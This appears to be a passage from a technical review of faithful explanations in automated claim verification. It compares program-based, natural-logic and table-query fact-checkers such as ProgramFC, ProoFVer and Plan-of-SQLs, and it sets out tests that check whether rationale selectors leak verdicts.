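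A builder can make the remaining steps more transparent by turning Verify into a select-then-predict system. Each step would then show the sentence it used to reach its result. This would increase run time, and each selector could still leak its answer through its choice of sentence.

### Functions that do not do what their names suggest

A function's name can mislead readers about what it does. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studied programs whose functions are small neural networks, called modules. In one task, the system decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of pictures. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, filters out those that aren't black, and checks whether the number stays the same.

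The researchers marked the correct output of each module in 536 examples and compared it with what the modules returned. The most accurate modular system got 71.2% of the final answers right, but its modules scored only 0.11 for agreement with the correct outputs, where the highest achievable score was 0.89. In one example, the "find" module missed a dog because it was also doing part of the work of "filter". The final answer was still right, so the accuracy score did not reflect the error.

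Training rewarded only the final answer, so the modules could divide the work in any way that produced it. Subramanian and colleagues used a simpler counting module that couldn't do the other modules' work, trained "find" and "filter" on their own tasks first, and hid words meant for one module from the others. Together, these changes raised the module score to 0.47 but lowered accuracy to 68.7%.

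Improving the modules' outputs doesn't always reduce answer accuracy. On DROP, a dataset of questions about text passages, training some modules directly brought the modules' outputs much closer to the correct ones and slightly raised the answer score, from 65.3 to 65.7. On the same dataset, adding a module that could answer a question in one step raised the score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules' outputs worse.

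Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the program in such a system still describes the computation exactly. It misleads readers because they expect a module named "find" to find things.

ProgramFC avoids the cause that Subramanian and colleagues identified because its functions were not trained together on final verdicts. Fine-tuning Question and Verify to improve the verdicts would bring the problem back. A developer can detect it by having people mark the correct result of each step in a few hundred programs, then scoring each step separately against those answers.

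### How the planner can settle the verdict

The planner never reads the evidence, but it determines what the functions will check. One of the hand-written examples in the Codex prompt leaves part of its claim unchecked. The claim is that *Blackstar* is the name of the David Bowie album that was recorded in secret. The program checks that Bowie released an album called *Blackstar*, then that he recorded an album in secret, and joins the results with AND. It doesn't check whether these are the same album. If Bowie recorded any album in secret, the same split would label the claim supported for every album he released.

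At the other extreme, the planner may not split the claim at all. For a claim about two works by Richard Strauss, Codex wrote a program with a single Verify call that repeated the entire claim. The program is valid, and its execution faithfully determines the verdict, but it explains no more than a direct answer from FLAN-T5 would.

A planner can also insert facts from memory. For the Cameron claim, it could skip the question about the director and write Verify("Christopher Nolan was born in Canada"). If the director's name were wrong, no later step would catch the mistake. In principle, a language model that already associates a claim with one verdict could split the claim in whatever way leads to that verdict, much like a dominant selector. But readers can notice this more easily than a selector's hidden decision, because the claim and the program are both short and any missing or added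 part is visible.

The risk grows if the planner learns from the verifier. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains claim splitting to suit the verifier that will check the pieces. This may well produce clearer pieces, but it could also favour vague statements that the verifier tends to accept. Joint training of a selector and a verdict model creates the same kind of feedback.

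### Voting over several programs

When ProgramFC takes a vote, no single program explains the verdict. Suppose three programs return false and two return true. Showing only one of the three would hide the disagreement, and each of the three may have returned false because a different step failed. A faithful explanation would have to include all five programs, their results and the vote count, which is a lot to read for a four-step claim.

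The vote improved ProgramFC's scores by about 1.5% on average, but not on the hardest claims. When the system had to find its own documents for four-step claims, a single program scored 59.16 and a vote among five scored 57.74. *Verify-in-the-Graph* (2025) reran ProgramFC with a different search method, and voting raised the score from 68.00 to 71.48 on two-step claims but lowered it from 53.96 to 53.21 on four-step claims.

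A vote can correct mistakes that differ between programs, but not mistakes they share. If the search engine can't find a crucial article, all five programs may fail. Even when mistakes are independent, voting helps only if each program is usually right. If each of five programs has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to 32%. A single program seems the better choice for a system meant to explain its verdicts.

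### Recovering the answer from the explanation alone

Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, proposes a stricter standard, under which an explanation counts as trustworthy if an independent executor can recover the correct answer from it without access to the original problem. The explanation must be a list of operations that doesn't reveal the answer or any intermediate values, since the executor could otherwise copy them.

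In Yang's experiments, the executor used GPT-4o-mini to interpret the steps and tools such as calculators to carry out the operations. On average, it recovered 98.1% of the originally correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 38.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The steps for a HotpotQA question don't contain the facts that the executor needs to look up, whereas those for a mathematics problem can include all the quantities.

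Claim verification is closer to the second case. HoVer's claims even derive from HotpotQA (*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, 2025). A ProgramFC program would therefore fail Yang's version of the test, because it doesn't contain the evidence. A fairer version would give the executor the program and the documents but withhold the claim. The executor should also use a different language model for Question and Verify. If the verdict often changes with the model, the written steps aren't specific enough to determine it.

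The definition has two weaknesses as a test of faithfulness. First, it requires the correct answer, so an accurate account of how a system reached a wrong verdict would fail, even though a developer needs that account to fix the system. Second, an executor's success shows only that the steps are sufficient to reach the answer, and the original model may not have followed them. ProgramFC avoids the second weakness because it reaches its verdict by running the program.

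### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Several newer systems score higher than ProgramFC on HoVer, but some of them give up part of what made its programs useful as explanations.

*Trification*, by Barik, Shou and colleagues (2025), plans a graph of steps that search for evidence, clear up vague references and draw intermediate conclusions. A language model then reads everything these steps gathered and gives the verdict. Because this model can weigh the evidence in any way, the verdict no longer follows from the step results by a visible rule. The graph faithfully records what the system looked up, but not how it reached the verdict.

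Bu and colleagues train a model to write out the evidence, a chain of intermediate conclusions and the verdict in one pass. No executor runs the chain, so nothing guarantees that the verdict depends on it. The training also rewards chains that have more pieces of evidence than conclusions and stay within a set length range. These rewards improved accuracy, but they also shape how the explanation looks.

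Jeon and Lee's GraphCheck turns a claim into simple statements with placeholders for unnamed people and things. It tries to identify these people and things in up to five different orders, and the claim is supported if every statement passes in at least one order. A reader can check the steps in a successful order, which is an advantage over a majority vote, but each extra order gives a false claim another chance to pass.

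With documents from a search, GraphCheck scored only 55.84 on four-step claims. Asking FLAN-T5 about the whole claim first, and running GraphCheck only if the answer was "not supported", raised the score to 63.13. But when FLAN-T5 answers "supported", the system returns that verdict without any steps. The module that answered DROP questions directly also improved the score by bypassing the steps.

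*Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2026) checks each claim whole instead of splitting it. It searches for the people and things the claim names, has a language model condense the results into one paragraph, and compares the claim with that paragraph. In one of the paper's examples, a system that splits claims confused the actor who starred in the film *East/West* with an unrelated man named John Hanson.

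The table compares these systems with ProgramFC on HoVer, using documents from a search. ProgramFC's score in the same study is in brackets.

| System | Measure | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trification, Barik and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 75.13 (70.30) | 66.42 (63.43) | 66.23 (57.74) |
| GraphCheck with a direct check first, Jeon and Lee | Macro-F1 | 73.73 (70.29) | 64.96 (61.82) | 63.13 (60.19) |
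| Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate, Sun and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 69.33 (69.78) | 63.98 (60.27) | 60.95 (56.41) |

The ProgramFC scores in the Trification row are the original ones from 2023, so some of that gain may come from a newer language model. Barik and colleagues also tested a version that can change its plan when evidence is missing. It gave the right verdict on 28% of the two-step claims and 50% of the four-step claims that the fixed version had got wrong. There are only two possible verdicts, so random guessing would get about half of these claims right.

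In *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep a visible rule for the verdict, which requires every statement in the claim to pass. They report state-of-the-art results on three datasets, including HoVer. Their system also turns the evidence into simple statements, but the model that checks each part of the claim still reads the original text because this makes it more tolerant of errors. Showing only the extracted statements would therefore omit some of what the model read.

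In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting a claim in itself helps a model verify it. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had people label each one and mark its evidence. Qwen3-14B had a macro-F1 of 56.4 when it read each rumour whole, 62.7 when it received the smaller claims with their own evidence and the correct labels, and 54.9 when it received them without the labels.

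In practice, a system has to predict those labels itself. With predicted labels, the score was 59.6 when each smaller claim had its own evidence but only 43.4 when the prompt repeated all the evidence for each claim. A program that gives every Verify call the same documents may have a similar problem.

The 62.7 is surprisingly low for a model that had the correct label for every part of the rumour. Akhter and colleagues let the model combine the labels and did not test a fixed rule such as AND. The model may have combined the labels badly, or the smaller claims may not have captured everything that made the rumour true or false. A builder can find out which by applying the program's final rule to human labels for a few hundred claims. If the rule often gives the wrong verdict even with human labels, better Question and Verify functions won't fix the system.

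## Proofs and table queries run by fixed rules

ProgramFC combines its results by fixed rules, but a language model still produces those results. In other designs, a language model or a search procedure writes a proof or a database query, then ordinary code with no learned model runs it and returns the verdict. Anyone can repeat that last step, sometimes by hand, and get the same verdict.

### A proof made of matched phrases

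*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) describes a system of this kind for text. It uses natural logic, which compares phrases directly instead of translating sentences into formulas. The language model BART reads the claim and five retrieved sentences, then writes a proof as a series of steps. Each step contains a phrase from the claim, a phrase from the evidence and the relation between them. The software makes BART copy the whole claim in order, and each evidence phrase must be an exact copy or a marker that nothing matches.

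A finite-state machine turns the relations into a verdict. It has one state for each verdict, starts at "supported" and moves at every step:

| Relation | Evidence phrase compared with claim phrase | From "supported" | From "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Same meaning | Supported | Refuted |
| Forward entailment | More specific: "football club" for "team" | Supported | Not enough information |
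| Reverse entailment | More general: "novel" for "*The Trial*" | Not enough information | Refuted |
| Negation | Exact opposite: "is not a short story" for "is a short story" | Refuted | Supported |
| Alternation | Incompatible: "novel" for "short story" | Refuted | Not enough information |
| Independence | None of these: "attracting" for "feeds" | Not enough information | Not enough information |

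Once the machine reaches "not enough information", it stays there. Negation holds between two descriptions when exactly one must be true, while alternation holds between incompatible descriptions that can both be false, as when something is neither a novel nor a short story.

One FEVER claim is that the grave digger chose *No Country for Old Men* as the best film of 2007. According to the evidence, the National Board of Review chose it.

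| Claim phrase | Evidence phrase | Relation | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Country for Old Men | No Country for Old Men | Equivalence | Supported |
| was selected | selected | Equivalence | Supported |
| as the best of 2007 | as the best of 2007 | Equivalence | Supported |
| by the grave digger | National Board of Review | Alternation | Refuted |

Only the last step changes the verdict, and a reader can judge that step without knowing any logic. Proofs can also show why a verdict is "not enough information". For the claim "Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors annually", the evidence shows that the castle attracts them. The proof marks "feeds" and "attracting" as independent, so a reader can see which part of the claim the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

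The fixed rules didn't lower accuracy on FEVER. The table compares ProoFVer with CorefBERT, a neural classifier that used the same retrieved sentences.

| Measure | ProoFVer | CorefBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on FEVER's test claims | 79.3% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy on the symmetric test set, where the claim's wording gives nothing away | 81.7% | 68.5% |
| Supported or refuted verdicts that changed when extra evidence was added | 6.2% | 10.3% |
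| Word overlap with human rationales (F1) | 93.3 | 87.6 |

ProoFVer's lead in accuracy depends on which system it is compared with. With a better retriever, ProoFVer scored 79.5%, while a newer classifier scored 79.2%. The gap between ProoFVer and CorefBERT on the symmetric set nearly closed when both trained on similar examples, although CorefBERT then lost more than nine points on ordinary FEVER claims and ProoFVer lost less than three.

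The overlap score is less impressive than it looks. It covers 300 claims, and its human rationales come from records of the words FEVER's annotators changed when they wrote each claim. Krishna and colleagues built ProoFVer's training proofs from the same kind of record, so the system had learned to put the decisive relation on the changed words.

### Relations that fit the verdict too well

The finite-state machine uses only the relations, so replacing every phrase in a proof with nonsense would leave the verdict unchanged. It also doesn't check whether the relations are correct. If BART marks "Prague" and "Prague" as incompatible, the machine still moves to "refuted". BART takes the claim and all the evidence as input before it generates the relations, so it could determine a verdict first and then generate a sequence of relations that produces it.

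FEVER has no human-written proofs, so Krishna and colleagues generated them for training. They used hand-written rules and dictionaries to fill in relations where possible, then discarded every sequence of relations that ended at the wrong verdict. For 93.6% of claims, two sequences remained. Training on an arbitrary choice between them gave 58.3% accuracy on the development set, compared with 80.2% when the annotators' records settled the choice. Since both sequences ended at the right verdict, reaching that verdict was not enough to make a good proof.

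In *QA-NatVer*, Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023) had people check 114 relations in proofs that ProoFVer and their own system, also called QA-NatVer, generated for 20 claims. They found that 63.4% of ProoFVer's relations were correct, compared with 87.8% of QA-NatVer's, even though ProoFVer's verdicts were almost ten points more accurate on FEVER. ProoFVer also gave identical phrases a relation other than equivalence, usually independence, 16.3% of the time.

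Aly and colleagues suspect that ProoFVer learned shortcuts to the verdict from its noisy training proofs. The errors on identical phrases fit that suspicion well. The rules for building the training proofs marked identical phrases as equivalent, so BART is very unlikely to have learned the mistake from them. If a shortcut had already led the model to "not enough information", its proof would need an independence relation somewhere, and the model might assign it to any phrase. This evidence is circumstantial, because an ordinary failure to match phrases could produce the same errors.

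For each pair of phrases, QA-NatVer asks a language model a yes-or-no question about each relation except independence, such as whether "in New Jersey" excludes "in New Orleans". If every answer is no, it assigns independence. The model sees only the two phrases, so it can't adjust its answers to suit a verdict on the whole claim. With the same 32 training claims, the best version of QA-NatVer got 70.3% of FEVER verdicts right and ProoFVer got 36.2%.

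But QA-NatVer chooses its proof partly by the verdict the proof leads to. A claim can be cut into phrases in many ways, and each way gives a different proof. The system picks the proof with the highest score, which depends partly on the probability the model assigns to that proof's verdict given the whole claim and all the evidence. In a smaller version of the system, removing this probability from the score lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 60.3%. That loss seems acceptable for a system whose purpose is to explain its verdicts.

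### Running a query on a table

Tables suit fixed execution because code can count, add and compare without error. *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains about 118,000 statements on 16,000 Wikipedia tables, each true or false according to its table. Annotators wrote the false statements by rewording true ones, and weren't allowed to just add "not" or "never". A BERT model that read only the statements got 50.5% right, so, unlike on FEVER, a verifier can't rely on their wording.

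Their program-based system, the Latent Program Algorithm, works as follows:

1. Link names and numbers in the statement to cells in the table.
2. Combine about 50 functions, such as count, filter and average, into many candidate programs.
3. Run each program on the table and keep those that return true or false.
4. Rank the programs with a small neural network, and use the result of the top one as the verdict.

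The ranker learns from the verdicts alone. It treats every program that returned the right verdict as a good example, whatever the program checked.

One table lists the results of a US House election in California. The statement that John E. Moss and Phillip Burton were both re-elected is true. A correct program checks both men's entries in the "result" column. A program that checks whether both are Democrats also returns true, and the ranker would learn from it just as readily. But the party check gives the wrong verdict on the claim that Moss and George Paul Miller were both re-elected, because Miller was a Democrat who lost renomination.

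The system often reached correct verdicts through wrong programs. It got 65.0% of verdicts right, but in a sample of 100 statements, Chen and colleagues found that it had linked the right cells in only 58%. When it had linked the right cells, its candidates included a correct program 51% of the time. It therefore had a correct program for less than 30% of statements, so more than half of its correct verdicts must have come from wrong programs. A system that used the correct program for 30% of statements and guessed at random on the rest would also score 65% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5). People scored 92.1% on a smaller test set.

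Each of those wrong programs was still a faithful explanation, because running it did produce the verdict. Running a program on several inputs exposes many programs that are right only by accident. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) used a dataset in which each sentence appears with four different images, and accepted a program only if it was right for all four. This lowers the chance of an accidental success from 1/2 to 1/16. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, run all the candidates on varied inputs and discard those whose results differ greatly from the majority's. That fails if most candidates share a mistake. An editor can test a single query more simply by changing Burton's result to a defeat and running the query again. If it still returns true, it wasn't checking whether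 he was re-elected.

### Language models that write the queries

*Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search for programs with a language model. Its system, Plan-of-SQLs, writes a plan in plain English, with at most one condition per step. It then turns each step into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and runs it on the table produced by the previous step. The last query returns the verdict.

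| System on TabFact | Who gives the verdict | With GPT-3.5 | With GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Language model | 70.5% | – |
| One SQL query | Query | 64.7% | – |
| Plan-of-SQLs | Query | 78.3% | 82.7% |
| Chain-of-Table | Language model, after code has edited the table | 80.2% | 84.2% |

The fully executed system was about two points less accurate than Chain-of-Table, but people who saw its steps could predict its verdict 93.0% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a single SQL query. Judging whether a verdict was correct was harder than predicting it, and GPT-4o-mini could do so from the steps only 76.7% of the time.

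Nguyen and colleagues say that the design guarantees complete faithfulness and hides no reasoning step. But when a query fails to run, a language model answers the question directly. This happened for 3.16% of TabFact statements, and those verdicts have no executed explanation. The planner also reads both the table and the claim, so it could work out the answer and write a plan to match.

Newer models do about as well by reasoning in words as by writing code. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on TabFact's complex statements. The model got 84.5% right with written reasoning, 86.4% with SQL and 85.9% with Python. With SQL and Python, the model still gave the verdict itself after reading the results of its code.

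Queries also handle missing evidence poorly because they return true or false and have no natural way to express "not enough information". Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *TabVer*, counted queries that failed to run as "not enough information", but found this unreliable because language models learn to write queries that do run. A query can also omit part of a claim. For example, one claim called the company Asiacom Philippine a major stakeholder in Globe Telecom, but the query didn't mention Globe Telecom.

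TabVer avoids both problems by extending natural logic to tables. Take the claim that in 2018 Ortegal, in Spain, had three municipalities and a population above 12,000. The table lists four municipalities with 12,238 people in total. TabVer splits the claim in two. A count of 4 is incompatible with "three municipalities", so the first half is refuted. A total of 12,238 entails "larger than 12,000", so the second half is supported. A fixed rule then refutes the whole claim because one half is refuted.

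After training on 64 claims, TabVer got 71.4% of verdicts right on FEVEROUS claims about tables. Binder, which writes SQL queries that can call a language model, got 62.7%, barely more than the 61.7% from always answering "refuted". On TabFact's tidier tables, the two were almost level, with TabVer at 65.6% and Binder at 65.1%. TabVer's execution doesn't run entirely by fixed rules either, because its language model writes out the sum of the populations, though code could easily recompute it.

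Fixed rules can also run on a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places and other things. Ahmadi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Fact Checking with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, extract weighted rules from such a graph and use a logic solver to combine them. One rule rejects the claim that Elon Musk founded Chevrolet because he was born after the company was founded. The rule can't be applied if the graph lacks the dates, so the system then has to estimate missing facts from web pages.

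### Signs that the decision came first

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls ProoFVer's explanations faithful by construction because the displayed proof fully determines the verdict. That is correct, but it covers only the executor. The component that writes the proof may have seen everything:

| System | What the writer reads | What the executor reads |
|---|---|---|
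| ProgramFC | Claim | Program and evidence |
| ProoFVer | Claim and evidence | Relations |
| QA-NatVer | Two phrases at a time, but the whole claim and evidence when choosing a proof | Relations |
| Plan-of-SQLs | Claim and table | Queries and table |

ProoFVer resembles a selector that leaks its verdict through its choice of rationale, but ProoFVer's relations have public definitions. "Alternation" therefore can't take on a private meaning between two networks, and a reader can check whether it holds between two short phrases.

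If the model that writes the proof picks the verdict first, its relations should be wrong more often than its verdicts suggest, as ProoFVer's were. The relation between the same two phrases should also change when someone edits an unrelated part of the evidence. The ability to justify either verdict on request would be another sign. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tests for this by telling language models to prove that a statement is true and, separately, that it is false. An accurate translation into logic should allow at most one of the two proofs. The same test on ProoFVer would need a person or a second model to check each relation, because its machine accepts any sequence of relations.

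A separate model that sees each pair of phrases alone can check whether a proof supports its verdict. If it assigns the same relations and the fixed rules give the same verdict, the phrases justify that verdict, even if nobody can tell whether the proof-writing model reached it before writing the proof. For tables, a builder can go further and show the planner only the column names, so it has to write the query without seeing the answer. This would probably cause more failed matches, since the planner wouldn't see how the table spells a name.

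### Claims that do not fit the rules

Natural logic handles some ordinary sentences badly. For the claim that the television series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, ProoFVer marked two negations. The first moved the machine to "refuted" and the second moved it back to "supported", although *Psych* is a comedy drama. For a claim that a song is "mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh, ProoFVer returned "supported" and wrote the same relations as it did without the word "mistakenly". Copying the whole claim into the proof doesn't ensure that every word affects the verdict.

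Dates and the order of a claim's parts cause other errors. The claim that North Vietnam existed only from 1934 to 1940 conflicts with the evidence on both the start and end dates, and the two resulting alternations lead to "not enough information" instead of "refuted". If TabVer hadn't split the claim about Ortegal, the same machine would have gone from "refuted" to "not enough information" when it reached the population. It would have ended at "refuted" if the two halves had been in the opposite order.

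Sometimes a proof is valid only because it puts the difficult part inside one step. "Not all birds fly" implies "Some birds do not fly", but natural logic can't derive this. Aly and Vlachos note that the most fine-grained correct proof marks "not all" and "some do not" as equivalent, which is what the reader might want explained.

Queries need a tidy table and a claim with a definite meaning. The Latent Program Algorithm found a program for 78% of claims on TabFact but only 41% on FEVEROUS, whose tables often have nested headers. TabFact's annotators also rejected statements with vague words such as "few", which are common in real claims. A query can't settle whether a politician's figures are cherry-picked, and translating that claim into SQL anyway would produce what *SoK* calls a "confidently wrong certificate", a valid result for a different question. A verifier should return such claims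 without a verdict, or mark any verdict that came from a language model instead of the executor.

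## Testing a finished system for leakage

The tests below run roughly from the least to the most resource-intensive. Each one misses some kind of leak, so a builder who runs only the first few can easily approve a system that leaks. All of them need labelled claims that are in neither the selector's nor the verdict model's training data.

### Change the text that the selector left out

For each test claim, the builder saves the rationale, replaces the rest of the document with text from another document, and runs the verdict model again. The verdict and its probabilities must stay the same, apart from rounding. The probabilities need checking because a leak could move "supported" from 0.95 to 0.80 without changing the verdict. If the verdict model is a language model, the builder should turn sampling off, because otherwise the verdict can change by chance.

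The tester then restores the original document, adds three irrelevant sentences at its start, and keeps the same sentences selected. This changes the rationale's position but not its text. If the probabilities change, the verdict model is receiving information about position.

Any change in these runs proves that information is bypassing the bottleneck. If nothing changes, the test shows only that the predictor receives nothing beyond what the bottleneck is meant to pass. The system that classified handwritten digits from one pixel would pass the replacement test, because its predictor received only that pixel and its location.

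### Train a model on the claims alone

The claim-only baseline measures how many verdicts can be predicted from the claim's wording alone, and it requires training a new model without evidence. Giving blank rationales to the finished verdict model is quicker, but that model may never have received a blank rationale in training and may do badly for that reason alone. The test would then underestimate how many verdicts can be predicted from the claim's wording.

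*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports a large difference between blanking an input and training without it in a related task. A small model read short descriptions of features inside a language model and predicted which words would activate each feature. With a blank description, it kept only 12% of its score. The same model trained without any descriptions reached 83% of the full score. Blanking made the descriptions look essential, although the model could get most of the score without them.

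The full system's lead over the baseline shows how much the rationale adds, but not whether the gain comes from the rationale's meaning or from a leak.

### Predict the verdict from the mask

The next test is to train a small classifier to predict the system's verdict from the mask alone, without the words. Jacovi and Goldberg found that masks often predict decisions better than chance, but so do harmless features such as the length of the text. The result therefore needs to be compared with that of a classifier that receives only the number of sentences in the document, and with the result for masks from a simple rule, such as picking the sentence that shares the most words with the claim.

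If the system's masks predict its verdicts much better than either comparison does, the selector is probably putting information about the verdict into its choice of positions. The verdict model can't use that information if it receives the sentences without their positions. Leakage is also possible when the masks predict the verdicts poorly, because the selector could encode the verdict through the words in the sentences it selects.

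### Give the same rationales to an independent model

EVAL-X, the test by Jethani and colleagues, looks for codes in both places. It trains a separate verdict model, h, on randomly chosen evidence. In the notation used here, training maximises

average of log h(y | c, r(D))

where y is the correct verdict and r(D) is a random selection from the document. The original version selects by coin toss, as REAL-X does in training. The toss ignores the document's content, so the choice of evidence tells h nothing about the verdict, and h has to learn from the evidence itself. With perfect training it would learn p(y | c, z), the probability of each verdict given the claim and the text of the rationale. The builder then gives h the system's own rationales and compares its accuracy with the system's.

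Training the new model on the system's rationales would miss the leak. If the selector picks dates for supported claims and place names for refuted ones, as in the earlier example, the new model would learn the same code and match the system's accuracy. In random sentences, dates would appear equally often with both verdicts, so a model trained on them would do little better than the claim-only baseline. Jethani and colleagues make this objection to ROAR, an earlier test that retrains a model on the altered inputs. *Don't be fooled* repeats it for codes carried by the locations of removed features.

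The table shows the results on handwritten digits. Of these systems, only REAL-X avoids joint training.

| System | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

In claim verification, random selections as short as the system's rationales would usually be irrelevant, so h would learn mostly to guess from the claim alone. The builder can instead draw more often from sentences that share words with the claim. This rule isn't perfectly neutral, because it depends on the text, but it hasn't been trained to signal a verdict.

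### Leaks that accuracy misses

The two models can have the same accuracy even when the selector leaks. In the example of Mayor Holt and the bus fares, a denial like hers accompanied a false claim 55% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when the selector passed it on. The independent model would give "refuted" a probability of 0.55, and the system's verdict model would give it 0.90. Both would return "refuted" for these claims and be right 90% of the time.

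The leak does affect the probabilities. The average log probability of the correct verdict is −0.33 for the system and −0.62 for the independent model (closer to zero is better), so a builder should compare these averages as well as accuracy.

Something similar happened in one of the artificial tasks that Jethani and colleagues used. Only 24% of L2X's selections included the feature that determined which other features mattered. Yet EVAL-X got 68.4% of examples right from L2X's selections, slightly more than the 67.1% that L2X's own predictor got right.

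Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score can't encode the label, but that a selection that encodes the label can still outscore one that doesn't. In an image task they built, a colour decides whether the upper or lower picture determines the label. A selector that showed the deciding picture but hid the colour scored −0.41, while one that always showed the lower picture, and so couldn't encode anything in its choice, scored −0.61.

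They therefore measure the leak directly:

leak = average of I(chosen; y | c, z)

Here "chosen" records whether the selector picks this text, and I measures how much someone who already has the claim and the text learns about the verdict from that fact. I is zero exactly when the selection encodes nothing by their definition. To estimate it, a builder trains a classifier to guess whether the selector would choose a passage, then checks whether knowing the correct verdict changes the guess. In the Holt example, knowing the verdict would change the guess, because the selector is more likely to select the denial when the claim is false.

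The full score, STRIPE-X, subtracts 20 times the leak from the EVAL-X score. This lowered the score of the selector that left out the colour to −0.87, below that of the honest selector. STRIPE-X also detected leakage in REAL-X, which left out the colour in every image when it could show only one of four patches.

These estimates depend on trained models, and Puli and colleagues warn that a badly trained model can give misleading scores. A useful selector for claim verification will also rarely score zero, so the measure is probably better for comparing two systems than for passing or failing one.

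A selector can also game EVAL-X. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes a selector that used four copies of the evaluator, trained with the same recipe. For each film review, it chose one word that would lead most copies to predict the intended label. The real evaluator got 84.0% right from that word, compared with 89.0% for the system being tested. A builder who tunes the selector against the evaluator may produce the same effect by accident, so it is safer to use the evaluator only for the final test.

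### Swap in evidence that points the other way

This test keeps the claim and changes the rationale so that the correct verdict flips. For the claim that Joan Crawford has had four marriages, "Crawford married four times" could become "Crawford married just twice". The new sentence should stay in the same position and have about the same length and punctuation, so that any signal the selector uses those properties to send stays the same. If the verdict is still "supported", it came from something other than the rationale's meaning, such as the claim's wording, the model's memory or a signal of this kind.

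The builder should then edit the document itself, including the sentence that lists her marriages, and run the whole system. If the verdict model follows the new evidence but the whole system doesn't, the selector isn't passing that evidence on. The symmetric version of FEVER has ready-made pairs for this test.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, ran a swap test on FEVER that changes the meaning of their main result. Their language models read the evidence and then the claim, and a simple classifier predicted the label from a model's internal states. For a small model trained from scratch, the classifier was 99.0% accurate when the states were averaged over the whole text, 98.4% over the claim's words and 44.0% over the evidence's words. They conclude that the label can be read from the claim text with little use of the evidence.

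The swap test contradicts this. When the claim stayed the same and the evidence changed, the whole-text classifier followed the new evidence in 98.2% of cases, which would be impossible if it relied on the claim alone. The states for the claim's words must already have contained information from the evidence, because the model had read the evidence first. The states for the evidence contained no information from the claim, because the model computed them before it reached the claim. The 99% is therefore not a claim-only baseline, and the 44% doesn't show that the model failed to use the evidence.

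A pretrained model did much worse on the same test, a weakness that its accuracy alone would not have revealed. The classifier got 84% of labels right from the claim's words, but when the evidence was swapped, it followed the new evidence in only 34% of cases and kept the old label in 46%.

A verdict model that passes the swap test can still have a leak. It may base its verdict on a clear contradiction but rely on a code when the rationale is vague.

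### Ask people for a verdict

People can take the verdict model's place and try to reach a verdict from the rationale. Jain and colleagues had three crowd workers do this for each of 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions.

| Text shown to the workers | Film reviews, correct answers | MultiRC, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-marked evidence | 99% | 87% |
| Unbroken span chosen by FRESH | 92% | 69% |
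| Random span of the same length | 84% | 65% |

The random spans were nearly as useful as FRESH's, which makes the 92% less impressive than it would look alone. With only 100 questions, the four-point difference on MultiRC could easily be chance. The workers' confidence was not a reliable guide either, since on MultiRC they rated it 2.85 out of 4 with random spans and 2.78 with FRESH's.

Claim verification needs another control, in which people see only the claim, because they may already know the answer. They should also be able to answer "can't tell". The most suspicious cases are those where the system is right but most readers can't tell, since the rationale doesn't contain enough evidence for the verdict. But readers can also miss a leak. If they accept Holt's denial as proof, they will agree with the system, and the test won't show that her party affected the selection.

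### Re-run programs with a different executor

When fixed rules run a query or proof, a second correct executor must return the same verdict, so any difference is a bug. For systems like ProgramFC, the builder can replace the language model behind Question and Verify with an unrelated one. Comparing every step works best, because two executors that guess between true and false will agree on half of the final verdicts by chance. If a step's result changes, either the step is ambiguous or one of the models made a mistake, and someone has to find out which.

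Agreement between executors doesn't show that the program is sound. If the program omits part of the claim, every executor will omit that part too. Both models may also answer from the same memorized fact instead of the documents. To test for this with the claim about James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar*, the builder could change Christopher Nolan's birthplace in the documents to Toronto. If Verify still returns false for "Christopher Nolan was born in Canada", it isn't using the documents.

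The second executor must receive only the written steps, not the first model's internal states, which can contain information missing from the text. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained models to read computer code, explain it and label properties such as its running time. A classifier could read the correct labels from the models' internal states during the explanation 98.6% of the time. But the written explanations gave the right running time in only about 18% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. One explanation of a sorting program began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass".

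The researchers deliberately trained the models on mismatched explanations, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary models make such mistakes. It does show that a model's internal states can contain the right answer while its written explanation describes something else. An executor given only the written explanation would have exposed the problem.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this audit are invented. A jointly trained system selects one sentence for each of 1,000 new claims, half of them supported and half refuted.

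| Measurement | Verdicts right (invented) |
|---|---|
| System | 90% |
| Independent model, same rationales | 74% |
| Claim-only baseline | 60% |

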